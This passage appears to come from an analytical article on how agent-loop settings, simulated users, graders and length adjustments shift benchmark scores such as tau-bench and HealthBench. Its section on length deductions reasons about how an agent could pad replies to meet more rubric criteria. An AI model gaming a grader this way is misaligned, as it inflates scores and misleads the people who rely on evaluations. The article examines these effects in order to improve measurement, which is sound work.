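*AlienBench* (2026) tests more recent models, but it scores how novel their descriptions of alien life are, a task with no right answers. Across a baseline prompt and five rewordings, GPT-6 Astra's average score ranged from 2.13 to 5.07 and Claude Opus 5.5's from 3.80 to 6.57. Each model answered each reworded prompt only 10 times, so chance could explain part of these ranges. One rewording also dropped the instruction to imagine, which arguably changes the task.

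### Open-ended answers

Most of this evidence comes from questions with short answers, whereas benchmarks such as HealthBench ask for free text. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compared the two kinds of task with a measure that needs neither an extractor nor a correct answer. It takes a reply that the model wrote to one version of a prompt and calculates how much the probability of that reply changes under another version:

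sensitivity = average over pairs of prompts of |log P(reply | other prompt) − log P(reply | own prompt)| ÷ number of tokens in the reply

A value of zero means the wording made no difference to the model. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, changing the template gave 1.05 on multiple-choice questions, while rephrasing gave only 0.13. On open-ended instructions, rephrasing had the larger effect, at 0.41 compared with 0.15 for templates. Seven of the eight models followed this pattern. All eight were small models from 2024 or earlier, but the pattern makes sense because a template often sets the form of a multiple-choice answer, while an open-ended reply can vary more with the wording.

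A larger test of instruction wording comes from Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. They had 15 models summarise 850 European Union legal documents with three prompts. The first was a generic request. The second added a role and some context, and the third also specified four sections modelled on the reference summaries. The overall score averages two measures of similarity to the reference with a model's judgement of factual correctness. Its mean over the 15 models rose only slightly as the prompts became more specific:

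| Prompt | Mean overall score |
|---|---|
| Generic request | 0.673 |
| Role and context | 0.681 |
| Four specified sections | 0.694 |

The typical model's score varied by 3.4 points across the prompts, about 14% of the 24.2-point gap between the best and worst models. Part of the rise presumably came from telling the models what the reference summaries looked like, which gave them extra information as well as different wording. A 3.4-point shift would matter much more on HealthBench Professional, where most of the scores OpenAI published are only a few points apart.

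HealthBench's rubrics remove the need to extract a letter or number from the reply, but layout can still affect the score. The invented rubric for the FODMAP item gives 5 of its 16 positive points for a table. If a harness told the model to answer in plain text without Markdown, a model that complied might list the same foods in a paragraph and lose 31 percentage points on that item, even if every food was correct.

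## Which settings of an agent's loop move its score?

An agent may send its model dozens of prompts before it finishes one test item, so the settings of its loop can change the score even if the model and the test stay the same.

Several of the best measurements come from tau-bench and its successor tau²-bench, which test agents on customer service. A second language model plays a customer, with instructions the agent can't see. The agent talks to the customer, uses tools to look up and change records, and must follow the company's policy. Each task counts as passed or failed.

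### Reasoning from earlier steps

Suppose a customer wants to change a flight, and a reasoning model works out that the fare forbids changes but allows the customer to cancel and rebook. The model then calls a tool to look up the fare. If the loop passes back only the tool call and its result, without the earlier reasoning, the model has to work out the rule again and may reach a different conclusion.

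MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, measured the effect on its M2 model by keeping or discarding the reasoning from previous rounds:

| Test | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau²-bench (customer service) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

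MiniMax published these figures because many users were discarding the reasoning by accident. Chat Completions, OpenAI's older and widely copied interface, had no way to send it back. OpenAI's newer Responses interface retains it, and *Why we built the Responses API* (Coffey and Mital, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 5% better on tau-bench for that reason alone. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's guide to GPT-5 reports a rise from 73.9% to 78.2% on one part of tau-bench. Both companies were promoting interfaces they sell, and neither published error estimates for these figures. Still, scores rose in both companies' results when the reasoning was kept, and a 23-point gap would be unlikely to arise by chance on a test of reasonable size.

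An agent can score slightly higher when its loop deletes some of its reasoning. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 coding, office, security and web tasks. After each step, a smaller model estimated how predictable each paragraph of the reasoning was, and the loop deleted the most predictable 80%. The average reward rose from 0.699 to 0.718, and the agent used 25.5% fewer input tokens. The loop deleted less than 80% of the paragraphs overall, because it kept all the reasoning when there was only one paragraph or when the history was too long for the smaller model.

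In their follow-up experiments, clearing old reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code to a file left the final score unchanged, but deleting the most recent reasoning lowered it. This suggests that old reasoning is useful when it contains conclusions that don't also appear in a file or a tool's output. That could explain why MiniMax's model lost 23 points in customer service but only 2.2 in software repair, where much of the work ends up in files. Nobody seems to have tested that explanation across the two kinds of task.

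A seemingly harmless edit can also make a loop lose the model's reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the Responses interface drops reasoning if the developer changes an earlier part of the conversation, such as a developer message or a tool call, which can make the answers worse. A loop that updated the time of day in its opening instructions before every call would presumably lose the reasoning each time.

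Stored conversations, such as those in HealthBench, contain the text of earlier replies but no reasoning from the system under test, so even native multi-turn input can't restore reasoning from earlier turns. In these conversations, whether the agent retains its reasoning matters only between the tool calls it makes while preparing its final reply.

### Trimming a long history

A loop also has to shorten the history when it becomes too long for the model. The simplest method, rolling truncation, drops the oldest messages, while compaction replaces them with a summary.

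OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a large effect from changing two loop settings on a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must discover. The benchmark's official loop discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, though it kept brief notes, and it dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

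The published scores don't show how much each setting contributed to the 25-point gain. Truncation takes effect only when the history is long, so it is unlikely to affect a HealthBench conversation with two or three user messages. It could still affect an agent that reads many web pages before answering, because tool results also fill the history.

### How the model calls a tool

With native tool calling, the loop sends each tool's name and parameters in a separate part of the request, and the model returns its call as structured data. The loop can instead describe the tools in the prompt, ask the model to write its call as text, and search the reply for it. Searching the reply creates the same problem as answer extraction, because a sensible call in an unexpected format may never run.

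MDIA's software had a closely related fault. The step that picks a specialist writes its choice as JSON, but it often put the JSON inside a forbidden code fence, which the software couldn't read. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that the software then silently used a default route. In a finished reply, this routing failure would look like a lack of specialist knowledge.

Little published evidence isolates the effect of the tool-call format. The closest is the gain from native messages in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, but message format is not quite the same setting as tool-call format.

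For some current models, the API limits which tool-call format a harness can use. GPT-6.2 accepts native tools only through Responses, so a harness built on Chat Completions would have to describe them in text. A score difference between the two APIs could then come from the tool-call format, the lost reasoning, or both.

### Three loops on the same coding tasks

The cleanest comparison of whole loops comes from coding. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) ran two models in three open-source loops on the same 50 command-line tasks. It kept the instructions, tests and time limit fixed and made the system prompts nearly identical. Each loop kept its own tools, method of loading files into the prompt, and rules for retrying work or passing it to sub-agents.

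| Agent loop | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved | MiniMax M2.5, solved | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

With the same model, pass rates differ by 0 to 8 points between loops. Most of the 95% intervals for these differences include zero, and the interval for the largest difference runs from −18 points to exactly 0. A difference of 8 points amounts to only four tasks. The study's breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks than the pass rates imply, and by those counts the largest difference would be 10 points.

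Loops with the same average score can be good at different things. With each model, OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode had identical pass rates, but OpenHands-SDK solved 69% of the tasks that involved writing a new program, compared with 38% for OpenCode. OpenCode did better at fixing bugs and processing data. These differences are only suggestive, since each category contains at most eight tasks.

The loops differed more in how they failed. OpenHands-SDK finished 14 of its 100 runs with a plausible but wrong solution, while the other two loops never did this. OpenCode was more likely to run out of time. It also averaged about two turns per task in which it neither changed a file nor issued a new command, roughly ten times as many as Goose.

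The study's headline result is a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task, but the accounting behind it looks doubtful. Goose's figure for Qwen works out at about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns. That is implausibly low, because a loop normally resends the instructions and the accumulated history on every call. The equivalent figure for OpenCode is about 26,000. Goose reports only one total, which may leave out text that the other two loops count, such as repeated input. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a likely contributor. OpenCode may well use many more tokens than Goose, but the true ratio could be far below 40.

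The results could be quite different for conversational agents, because in these coding tasks the instructions arrive once, nobody replies to the agent, and a program tests the result at the end. The study therefore doesn't measure the effect of dropping reasoning between a customer's messages or changing the model that plays the customer. It also compares three well-developed loops, whereas the largest effects in MiniMax's and OpenAI's experiments came from loops that discarded something the model could have used. A range of 0 to 8 points is not a safe estimate for customer service, where MiniMax's model gained 23 points from a single setting.

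The differences in how agents fail are more likely to carry over to conversational agents. A conversational agent can also give up early, declare success too soon or run out of time, and two loops with equal pass rates may differ in how often each happens.

### Turn and token limits

Vats and Golev capped Goose and OpenHands-SDK at 40 turns per task, but OpenCode had no such setting and could run until the 15-minute time limit. With MiniMax M2.5, Goose solved four fewer tasks than OpenCode, and eight of its failures came from reaching the cap. The cap may therefore have contributed to this gap, the largest in the study. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because OpenHands-SDK matched OpenCode's 46% under the same cap, although the loops define a turn differently.

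Without a cap on turns, OpenCode reached 40 turns in 6 of 48 recorded runs with Qwen and 14 of 48 with MiniMax M2.5. Vats and Golev say most of these runs failed anyway, so cutting them off would have lowered its pass rate only a little. A turn limit lowers the score only when it stops runs that would have succeeded, so the number of runs that reach the limit doesn't show how much it changes the score.

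Token limits can matter much more on long tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. Performance was still improving at the highest budget, so even that result understated what the model could achieve. A customer-service conversation needs far fewer tokens, but a cap on turns could still cut it short if the customer provides information slowly.

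### More tools, more sub-agents

An agent's loop also determines how many tools it offers the model. Extra tools give the model more ways to solve a task and more ways to go wrong. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarnessBench*, compared agents that had only the tools labelled as necessary for each task with agents that had the full collection. They repeated this with skills, which are written procedures that an agent can look up, and with specialist sub-agents. All the agents below used GPT-5, and the tasks came from two existing benchmarks, EnterpriseOps-Gym and Agents' Last Exam. The table gives the percentage of tasks they passed:

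| What the loop offered | EnterpriseOps-Gym, needed only → everything | Agents' Last Exam, needed only → everything |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 26.0 → 30.2 | 11.6 → 12.2 |
| Skills | 18.9 → 18.9 | 7.4 → 8.3 |
| Sub-agents | 6.5 → 8.8 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

The rows use different sets of tasks, so the table doesn't show whether tools work better than sub-agents. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, the full catalogue of tools raised the pass rate by 4.2 points but nearly tripled token use, from 27.2 million to 75.8 million. The extra tools may have helped because the labels cover the tools a solution requires but leave out others that are useful for checking the work.

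In the sub-agent experiments, the lead agent has no tools of its own and must delegate everything to specialists. Offering it the full set of specialists raised the score on one benchmark and lowered it on the other, but both changes are small compared with the uncertainty (the 8.8% is ±4.5 points). Skills made little difference, and GPT-5 hardly used them in the default setup.

Ke and colleagues also followed the same tasks as the collection grew in stages. Performance on earlier tasks fell by 12.1% with more tools, 13.8% with more skills and 46.4% with more sub-agents, though Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* project page gives 34.7% as the largest fall. These are relative losses, and the sub-agent pass rates start very low. An agent with a 5% pass rate passes about three of the 63 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, so losing one or two of them would be enough for a fall of that size.

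These drops are compatible with the higher pass rate with the full tool catalogue, because one comparison starts from tools chosen for each task, while the other starts from a smaller general catalogue and covers only the tasks introduced early on.

Memory between tasks had a larger effect on EnterpriseOps-Gym. The best method for letting the agent keep lessons from separate practice tasks raised its pass rate with the full tool catalogue from 30.2% to 38.6%, but the same method lowered the pass rate on Agents' Last Exam from 12.2% to 10.1%. An agent whose memory stays on between test items may therefore behave differently by the end of the test.

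### Retries and empty replies

In MDIA's worst run, the model returned an empty reply on 20 of the 525 HealthBench Professional tasks. TietAI made the software retry after an empty reply, and a later run had only one. Cruz and Rey-Blanco credit this and four other reliability fixes with recovering about 3 to 4 points.

The empty replies alone can't account for all of that range. If an empty reply scores 0 and every one of the 19 recovered replies were perfect, the benchmark score would rise by

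19 × 100 ÷ 525 = 3.6 points

At the 62.7 that MDIA's latest version averages under the GPT-5.4 grader, the gain would be

19 × 62.7 ÷ 525 = 2.3 points

Even a 3-point gain would require the recovered replies to average 83. The other fixes might have produced the rest of the gain, but the fix for JSON in code fences probably didn't contribute, because it repaired the choice of specialist, a step that MDIA's test runs did not reach until v1.0.50.

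The number of recovered replies may also be lower than 19. If every retry fails, the software now returns a short notice that the model produced no output, which is not empty but is unlikely to earn points for medical advice. The paper doesn't specify whether such notices count towards the one remaining empty reply.

Retrying after a technical fault is different from giving the agent another chance after a bad answer. The distinction is harder to make when a model refuses by returning an empty reply, as Claude Opus 5 sometimes did in HealthBench-Psych. A loop that retries every empty reply could turn some of these refusals into answers. Technical faults are common enough to matter beyond MDIA. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, calls bugs and instabilities at the companies that provide access to models the biggest source of evaluation errors.

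### Testing one agent instead of seven parts

MDIA's early runs had a more basic problem. Up to v1.0.41, they called only the intake agent, so the specialist branches and the steps that write and check the answer never ran. The first test of the full seven-part system was v1.0.50:

| Version | What the harness called | Gemini grader | GPT-5.4 grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0.41 | Intake agent alone | 67.44 | 57.75 |
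| v1.0.50 | Full system | 67.71 | 61.66 |

Cruz and Rey-Blanco conclude from the Gemini scores that the full system performs about as well as the single agent. The two differ by only 0.27 points, so the harness could call the wrong endpoint for many versions without an obvious change in the score. Under the GPT-5.4 grader, though, the full system scores 3.9 points higher. TietAI also changed the agent's search instructions and citation format between these versions, so neither difference isolates the effect of the full system's other parts.

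The mistake also undermines some of the paper's explanations for its earlier gains. The paper attributes a gain of 3.1 points by v1.0.36 to the specialist branches, but the test runs of that version called only the intake agent, so the branches can't have raised the score. A log of which steps ran for each item would have shown this immediately.

### The model that plays the customer

In tau-bench, the customer's messages depend on what the agent says, so the harness needs a model to write them. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and gave the customer's role to seven different models. The table shows the percentage of 375 tasks from the tau-bench family that the same agent passed, with each of the four domains counting equally in the mean:

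| Model playing the customer | Telecom | Airline | Retail | Banking | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 96.5 | 88.0 | 88.6 | 45.4 | 79.6 |
| Sonnet-4-6 | 94.7 | 88.0 | 85.1 | 45.8 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 89.5 | 92.0 | 86.0 | 44.3 | 77.9 |
| Gemma-31B | 91.2 | 84.0 | 76.3 | 43.3 | 73.7 |
| Gemma-26B | 83.3 | 88.0 | 72.8 | 43.8 | 72.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.7 | 80.0 | 71.9 | 41.2 | 72.0 |
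| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 | 45.4 | 64.4 |

The mean varies by 15.2 points depending on the simulated customer, and the retail score by almost 30. Excluding GPT-5.4-mini, the customer with which this agent scores lowest, cuts the variation in the mean by about half, leaving a range of 72.0 to 79.6. Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once with each customer, so some of the variation is due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of almost 30 points on 114 retail tasks.

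The private instructions tell the customer to wait until the agent asks for information, but customers often volunteered it. One began a telecom call by giving a name and phone number. Volunteering information lowered the agent's pass rate by only 4.3 points on average, and the direction varied. But in the tasks the agent passed, it made about one fewer tool call when the customer had volunteered information, so it did less of the work the test was supposed to measure.

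The agent's pass rate dropped much more, by 51.5 points, when customers abandoned their goal or ended the conversation too soon. Overall, 24.4% of the tasks the agent passed contained some breach of the customer's instructions. The exact rate is uncertain because Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria for these breaches and judged them, and one author checked only a small sample.

The effect of a turn limit also depends on the choice of customer. The average number of turns the agent needed differed by 26% across the seven customers. A limit that rarely cuts off conversations with a talkative customer could therefore cut off many with a customer who waits to be asked for information.

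Other experiments found smaller but still substantial differences. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a GPT-4o agent's success rate on tau-bench's retail tasks differed by nearly 9 points depending on whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 or Sonnet 4.5 played the customer. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that use apps and can ask the user for help, a GPT-5.5 agent's task-completion score was 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5. The paper describes its simulated user as stable because the standard deviation across models was only 2.2 points, but the gap between two competing agents could easily be 5.3 points.

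Even if simulated users agreed with each other, they might not behave like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 models with 451 people on the same 165 tau-bench tasks. The models were more uniform and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds.

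HealthBench avoids this source of variation because its user messages are already in the dataset, but not all newer health tests do. In *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a simulated patient talks to an agent that can book appointments and handle prescriptions. Ten models in the same agent loop had pass rates from 32% to 88% on triage, which includes finding out how urgent a problem is before acting. A patient who mentions chest pain without being asked makes that easier, so replacing the model that plays the patient could change these scores even if the agent stayed the same.

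## How can the score change when the responses stay the same?

A tester can rescore an agent's stored replies without running the agent again. The score can change if the tester uses a different grader, shows the grader a different part of the conversation, corrects for length differently or combines the scores of several turns by a different rule.

### Lenient and strict graders

Cruz and Rey-Blanco had two models grade the same replies from MDIA v1.0.50. The score was 61.7 with GPT-5.4 and 67.7 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. ChatGPT for Clinicians has a published score of 59.0, so MDIA leads by 2.7 points with GPT-5.4 as the grader and by 8.7 with Gemini. The comparison using GPT-5.4 is fairer because OpenAI also used it as its grader.

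Graders can easily differ by this much, as the three that Flathers and colleagues used on identical replies did. Here are the HealthBench-Psych scores of seven of their 20 systems, converted to points:

| System | Graded by GPT-4.1 | Graded by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Graded by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 60.0 | 58.6 | 69.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8 | 58.2 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 56.9 | 67.2 |
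| GPT-4.1 | 48.3 | 46.2 | 59.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.9 | 41.3 | 53.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 12.5 | 12.9 | 27.3 |

On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the replies 12.2 points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but all three graders ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings that equals 1 when they are identical, was at least 0.926 for every pair of graders.

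The difference in severity varies with the model being scored. Gemini's score for Kimi K2.6 was 9.5 points higher than GPT-4.1's, but its score for GPT-3.5-turbo was 14.8 points higher. Subtracting a fixed number from Gemini's scores therefore wouldn't turn them into GPT-4.1's.

A grader's general severity or leniency can also look like favouritism. Compared with the other two graders, Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to favour Google's models by 12.2 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 seemed to mark down models from their own companies by 5.9 and 4.4 points. Once Flathers and colleagues corrected for each grader's general severity, all three effects shrank to less than a point. MDIA runs on Gemini models and scored higher when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded it. Either bias or general leniency could produce that gap, and grading only one system can't show which did.

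A tester can change the grader without meaning to. The version of HealthBench that Inspect Evals documents uses GPT-4o-mini as the grader by default, which is not the grader the original benchmark used.

Even an empty reply doesn't reliably score zero. Of the empty refusals that Flathers and colleagues graded, one averaged −0.34 across the three graders and another averaged +0.15. An empty reply can lose points if a negative criterion describes an omission, such as failing to mention a risk. The positive score is harder to explain, but an empty reply arguably meets a criterion that only requires avoiding something.

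MDIA's 6-point gap may come from a length deduction rather than a difference in the graders' severity. GPT-5.4's scores include the deduction, but the MDIA paper doesn't specify whether Gemini's do.

### What length costs

A long reply has more chances to meet a rubric's criteria, so an agent could raise its score by adding text that few users would want. To counter this, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much the score rises with length. HealthBench Professional deducts that amount from replies over 2,000 characters. On a scale from 0 to 100, the formula is

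adjusted score = unadjusted score − 0.00294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the August versions of that model, states this rate as 1.47 points per 500 characters. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. The rate is 2.99 points on the original HealthBench and 3.92 on HealthBench Hard.

The adjustment can decide which model comes out ahead. On the original HealthBench, OpenAI reports these scores:

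| Model | Average length | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1,922 | 50.9 | 51.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,567 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,514 | 52.1 | 55.0 |

Luna is 0.2 points behind GPT-5.5 Instant before the adjustment and 1.9 points ahead after it. Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant grows from 1.2 points to 3.6, so two-thirds of the improvement that OpenAI highlights comes from shorter replies. Shorter replies may really benefit users, but in a different way from better medical content.

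The deduction is small compared with the value of a single criterion. In the four-criterion rubric for the FODMAP item, advising the user to work with a dietitian earns 4 of 16 points, or 25 percentage points on that item. Adding a 100-character sentence deducts about 0.3 percentage points. An agent that doesn't know what the rubric contains still gains on average by adding 500 characters if they have more than a 6% chance of meeting a 4-point criterion. The adjustment discourages padding without making it worthwhile to leave out useful advice.

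### A higher score for shorter replies

TietAI tried to reduce the deduction in MDIA v1.0.53, which aims for replies of no more than 3,000 characters. The average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. These are new replies, so their content changed as well as their length, but the formula can separate the two effects on the score:

| | v1.0.50 | v1.0.53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 4,383 | 2,789 | −1,594 |
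| GPT-5.4 grader, published score | 61.66 | 62.72 | +1.06 |
| Estimated length deduction | 7.01 | 2.32 | −4.69 |
| GPT-5.4 grader, estimated score before deduction | 68.67 | 65.04 | −3.63 |
| Gemini grader, published score | 67.71 | 65.85 | −1.86 |

The published score rose by about 1 point because the deduction shrank by 4.7 points while the rubric score fell by only about 3.6. The shorter replies apparently met fewer criteria, or ones worth fewer points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the gain mainly to the smaller deduction, but they conclude that the limit removed no clinical content. Their evidence is that the number of replies scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. That count doesn't detect replies that lost a few criteria but still scored above zero.

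The Gemini score fell too, from 67.71 to 65.85. A footnote in the paper reverses these figures and reports a rise, which would mean both graders preferred the shorter replies. The footnote is almost certainly wrong, because the paper's tables and its discussion of v1.0.53 consistently report a fall.

The deductions in the table are estimates based on average response length. This method works if the adjustment raises scores for replies under 2,000 characters as well as lowering them for longer ones, as OpenAI describes. OpenAI's own figures fit this. GPT-5.6 Sol averages 2,894 characters on HealthBench Professional, which implies a deduction of 2.6 points, and its score drops from 56.6 to 54.0. But Cruz and Rey-Blanco mention only a penalty above 2,000 characters. If their harness gives no bonus for shorter replies, estimates based on average length are too low. For example, two replies of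 1,000 and 5,000 characters average 3,000, which implies a deduction of 2.9 points, but penalizing only the longer reply would give an average deduction of 4.4.

Replies that score zero could have the opposite effect. If TietAI's harness doesn't let a reply's score go below zero, the deduction can't lower these scores any further. Leaving out the 83 and 80 replies that scored zero, and assuming the rest were of average length, reduces the estimated fall in the rubric score from 3.6 points to 2.9. The size of the fall is uncertain, and some of it may be due to chance, but a smaller deduction still explains the published gain better than improved content does.

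### Do the two graders really disagree?

Cruz and Rey-Blanco infer from these results that the graders disagree about whether shortening the replies was worthwhile. This depends on whether the Gemini scores include the length adjustment. If they don't, they belong next to GPT-5.4's scores before the deduction:

| Version | GPT-5.4 grader, before deduction | Gemini grader, if unadjusted |
|---|---|---|
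| v1.0.50 | 68.67 | 67.71 |
| v1.0.53 | 65.04 | 65.85 |

The two graders are then within a point of each other on both versions, and both score the shorter replies lower. The 6-point gap would come from the harness's arithmetic, not the graders. If Gemini's scores do include the deduction, they were about 74.7 and 68.2 before it. Gemini would then be the more lenient grader, and its scores would show a larger loss of content, about 6.5 points.

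The evidence slightly favours the explanation that only GPT-5.4's scores are adjusted, because the deduction appears in the paper's results tables only beside those scores. This would also help explain why MDIA's score rose by 3.9 points with GPT-5.4 but only 0.3 with Gemini between two earlier versions, v1.0.41 and v1.0.50. The adjustment alone would produce that difference if v1.0.50's replies were about 1,200 characters shorter. This is plausible because the full system includes a step meant to shorten answers, which the earlier test runs had bypassed.

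However, the gap between the graders stayed at almost 9 points when TietAI changed the reasoning model in v1.0.39, even though replies became 13% to 35% shorter in at least three specialties. If only GPT-5.4's scores included the deduction, the gap should have narrowed. The paper gives no overall lengths for those versions, so it's hard to tell by how much.

Even if both sets of scores are adjusted for length, the same rate may not suit both graders. OpenAI estimated the rate from its own models, and another grader might give more or less credit for extra length. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also object that the deduction treats references and safety warnings as padding. In their data, replies under 2,000 characters scored 0.47 on average, while those between 4,000 and 5,000 scored 0.71. Difficult questions may need longer answers, though, so these averages don't show that adding text to a short reply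 would improve it. They suggest that clinicians check how length relates to quality, which would be a better test.

### The conversation that the grader reads

HealthBench's grader prompt, which Flathers and colleagues reprint, contains the conversation as text. In the prompt's worked examples, the conversation is one continuous passage with "user:" or "assistant:" before each message. The grader therefore receives a flattened conversation even if the agent received a native message list.

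This flattening probably harms the grader less than the agent. An agent has to continue the conversation and recognise which replies are its own. A grader only has to assess a document that other people and models wrote, and a transcript presents it that way. The grader still has to work out from the labels where the last reply begins.

A mismatch between what the agent and the grader see can distort the score more. Under last-user flattening, the sensible reply to the FODMAP item is to ask which diet the user means. But in the grader's transcript, the user named the diet two messages earlier, so the agent seems to have ignored it.

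That reply scores 0 under the invented rubric. If the rubric also deducted 4 points for asking for information the user had already given, the reply would score −4 ÷ 16, or −25%. A grader given only the final message would have no basis for the deduction, so it would still score the reply 0.

Hiding the earlier messages from the grader would be a poor solution. A real user who had just asked about FODMAP would find the question annoying, so the lower score accurately reflects the user's experience, even though the harness caused the problem.

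The grader can check some criteria without seeing the earlier conversation. For example, one criterion states that the diet excludes onion, so if the agent guesses that the user means a diabetes diet and lists onion as permitted, the grader can deduct the 6 points without seeing the first question. But when a criterion requires the agent to keep the food groups from its earlier explanation, the grader cannot check it without seeing that explanation.

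Huang and colleagues varied how much of the conversation a grader received. When GPT-5 received the whole conversation, it rated replies written without the assistant's earlier messages modestly worse than replies written with them. When it got only the user's messages, it often rated the two groups about equally.

The second comparison was included because a long history might distract the grader as well as the model under test. That may explain some of the difference. But a grader without the earlier replies also can't detect when a new reply contradicts or repeats them, or misinterprets a reference such as "the second one". The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so the more favourable result isn't necessarily more accurate.

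In the main comparison, GPT-5 read the reasoning as well as the final replies of three of the four models. Users often see only the final reply, and a persuasive chain of reasoning could make a weak answer look better. To check for this, Huang and colleagues ran another comparison using only the final replies.

Giving a grader the full history helps only if it can use that history. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models as graders on pairs of conversations based on the same documents. One conversation in each pair had a single planted flaw, such as contradicting an earlier answer or forgetting an instruction given at the start. A grader got credit only if it picked the better conversation, found the turn with the flaw and named the right kind of flaw.

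The best and worst graders' ratings differed by almost 1,200 Elo points, the unit used to rank chess players. On the usual Elo scale, the best grader's odds of judging a given pair correctly would be about 1,000 times the worst grader's. Weaker graders tended to answer with the same kind of flaw repeatedly. Tang and colleagues rewrote the prompt for one mid-ranked grader, but the grader still didn't match the models with the best accuracy for their cost.

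HealthBench's grader has an easier task, because each call specifies one criterion and one reply to check. A grader that can't find an unspecified flaw may still be able to tell whether a reply contains a table. These experiments are more relevant to harnesses that ask a model for an overall verdict on a long conversation. None of them changes the layout of the history while keeping its content fixed, so they don't measure how a labelled transcript affects the grader's accuracy.

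### The same replies under a different rubric

Changing the criteria can alter many verdicts, even with the same grader. Hisada and colleagues compared a machine translation of 79 HealthBench cases with a version that doctors had adapted for Japan. In one criterion, the doctors replaced a foreign ambulance service's numbers with 119, Japan's emergency number. A reply with the correct advice for Japan could lose credit under the translated criterion.

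When identical replies were graded under both rubrics, 17.7% of verdicts changed on the criteria that differed. Regrading the replies with the same criteria changed 7.3% of verdicts, so the new wording probably accounts for roughly 10 of the 17.7 percentage points.

These changes had a much smaller effect on the overall scores. The average across 18 models differed by only 2.7 points between the two versions, and the rankings were fairly similar, with a Kendall's τ of 0.817. Verdicts that change in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. The translated rubric could therefore produce a reasonable leaderboard while giving wrong feedback on individual replies.

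Doctors don't always agree on these verdicts either. Pairs of doctors who judged the same reply against the same criteria agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements before discussing their differences, so a grader that disagrees with one doctor may agree with another.

### One score from several turns

HealthBench grades only the last reply, but other benchmarks grade several replies in each conversation and combine the scores. Jia and colleagues found that benchmarks use the mean, the minimum or the maximum. Multi-IF, which tests instruction-following, uses the mean. MT-Bench-101, which tests general conversation, and SafeDialBench, which tests safety, use the minimum.

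Suppose the FODMAP conversation continues until the agent has explained the diet, made the table, written a shopping list and suggested a recipe. The four replies score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 1.0. The third score is low because the shopping list includes garlic, which the diet excludes.

| Rule | Calculation | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 1.0) ÷ 4 | 0.75 |
| Minimum | Lowest of the four | 0.30 |
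| Maximum | Highest of the four | 1.00 |
| Last reply only | Fourth score | 1.00 |

Each of these rules can make sense. The minimum suits a safety test, where one dangerous reply may matter more than several good ones. The maximum suits a task where the user needs only one correct solution. Laban and colleagues scored their sharded conversations in much the same way, by counting the best attempt. With the mean, the garlic counts as one mistake among four replies.

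Scoring by the minimum also makes longer conversations harder to pass. If each reply has an independent 90% chance of being acceptable, an agent has about a 66% chance of completing four replies without a failure, and about a 35% chance of completing ten. The expected mean is 90% in both cases, so the minimum could make an agent seem worse in long conversations even though its replies were just as good.

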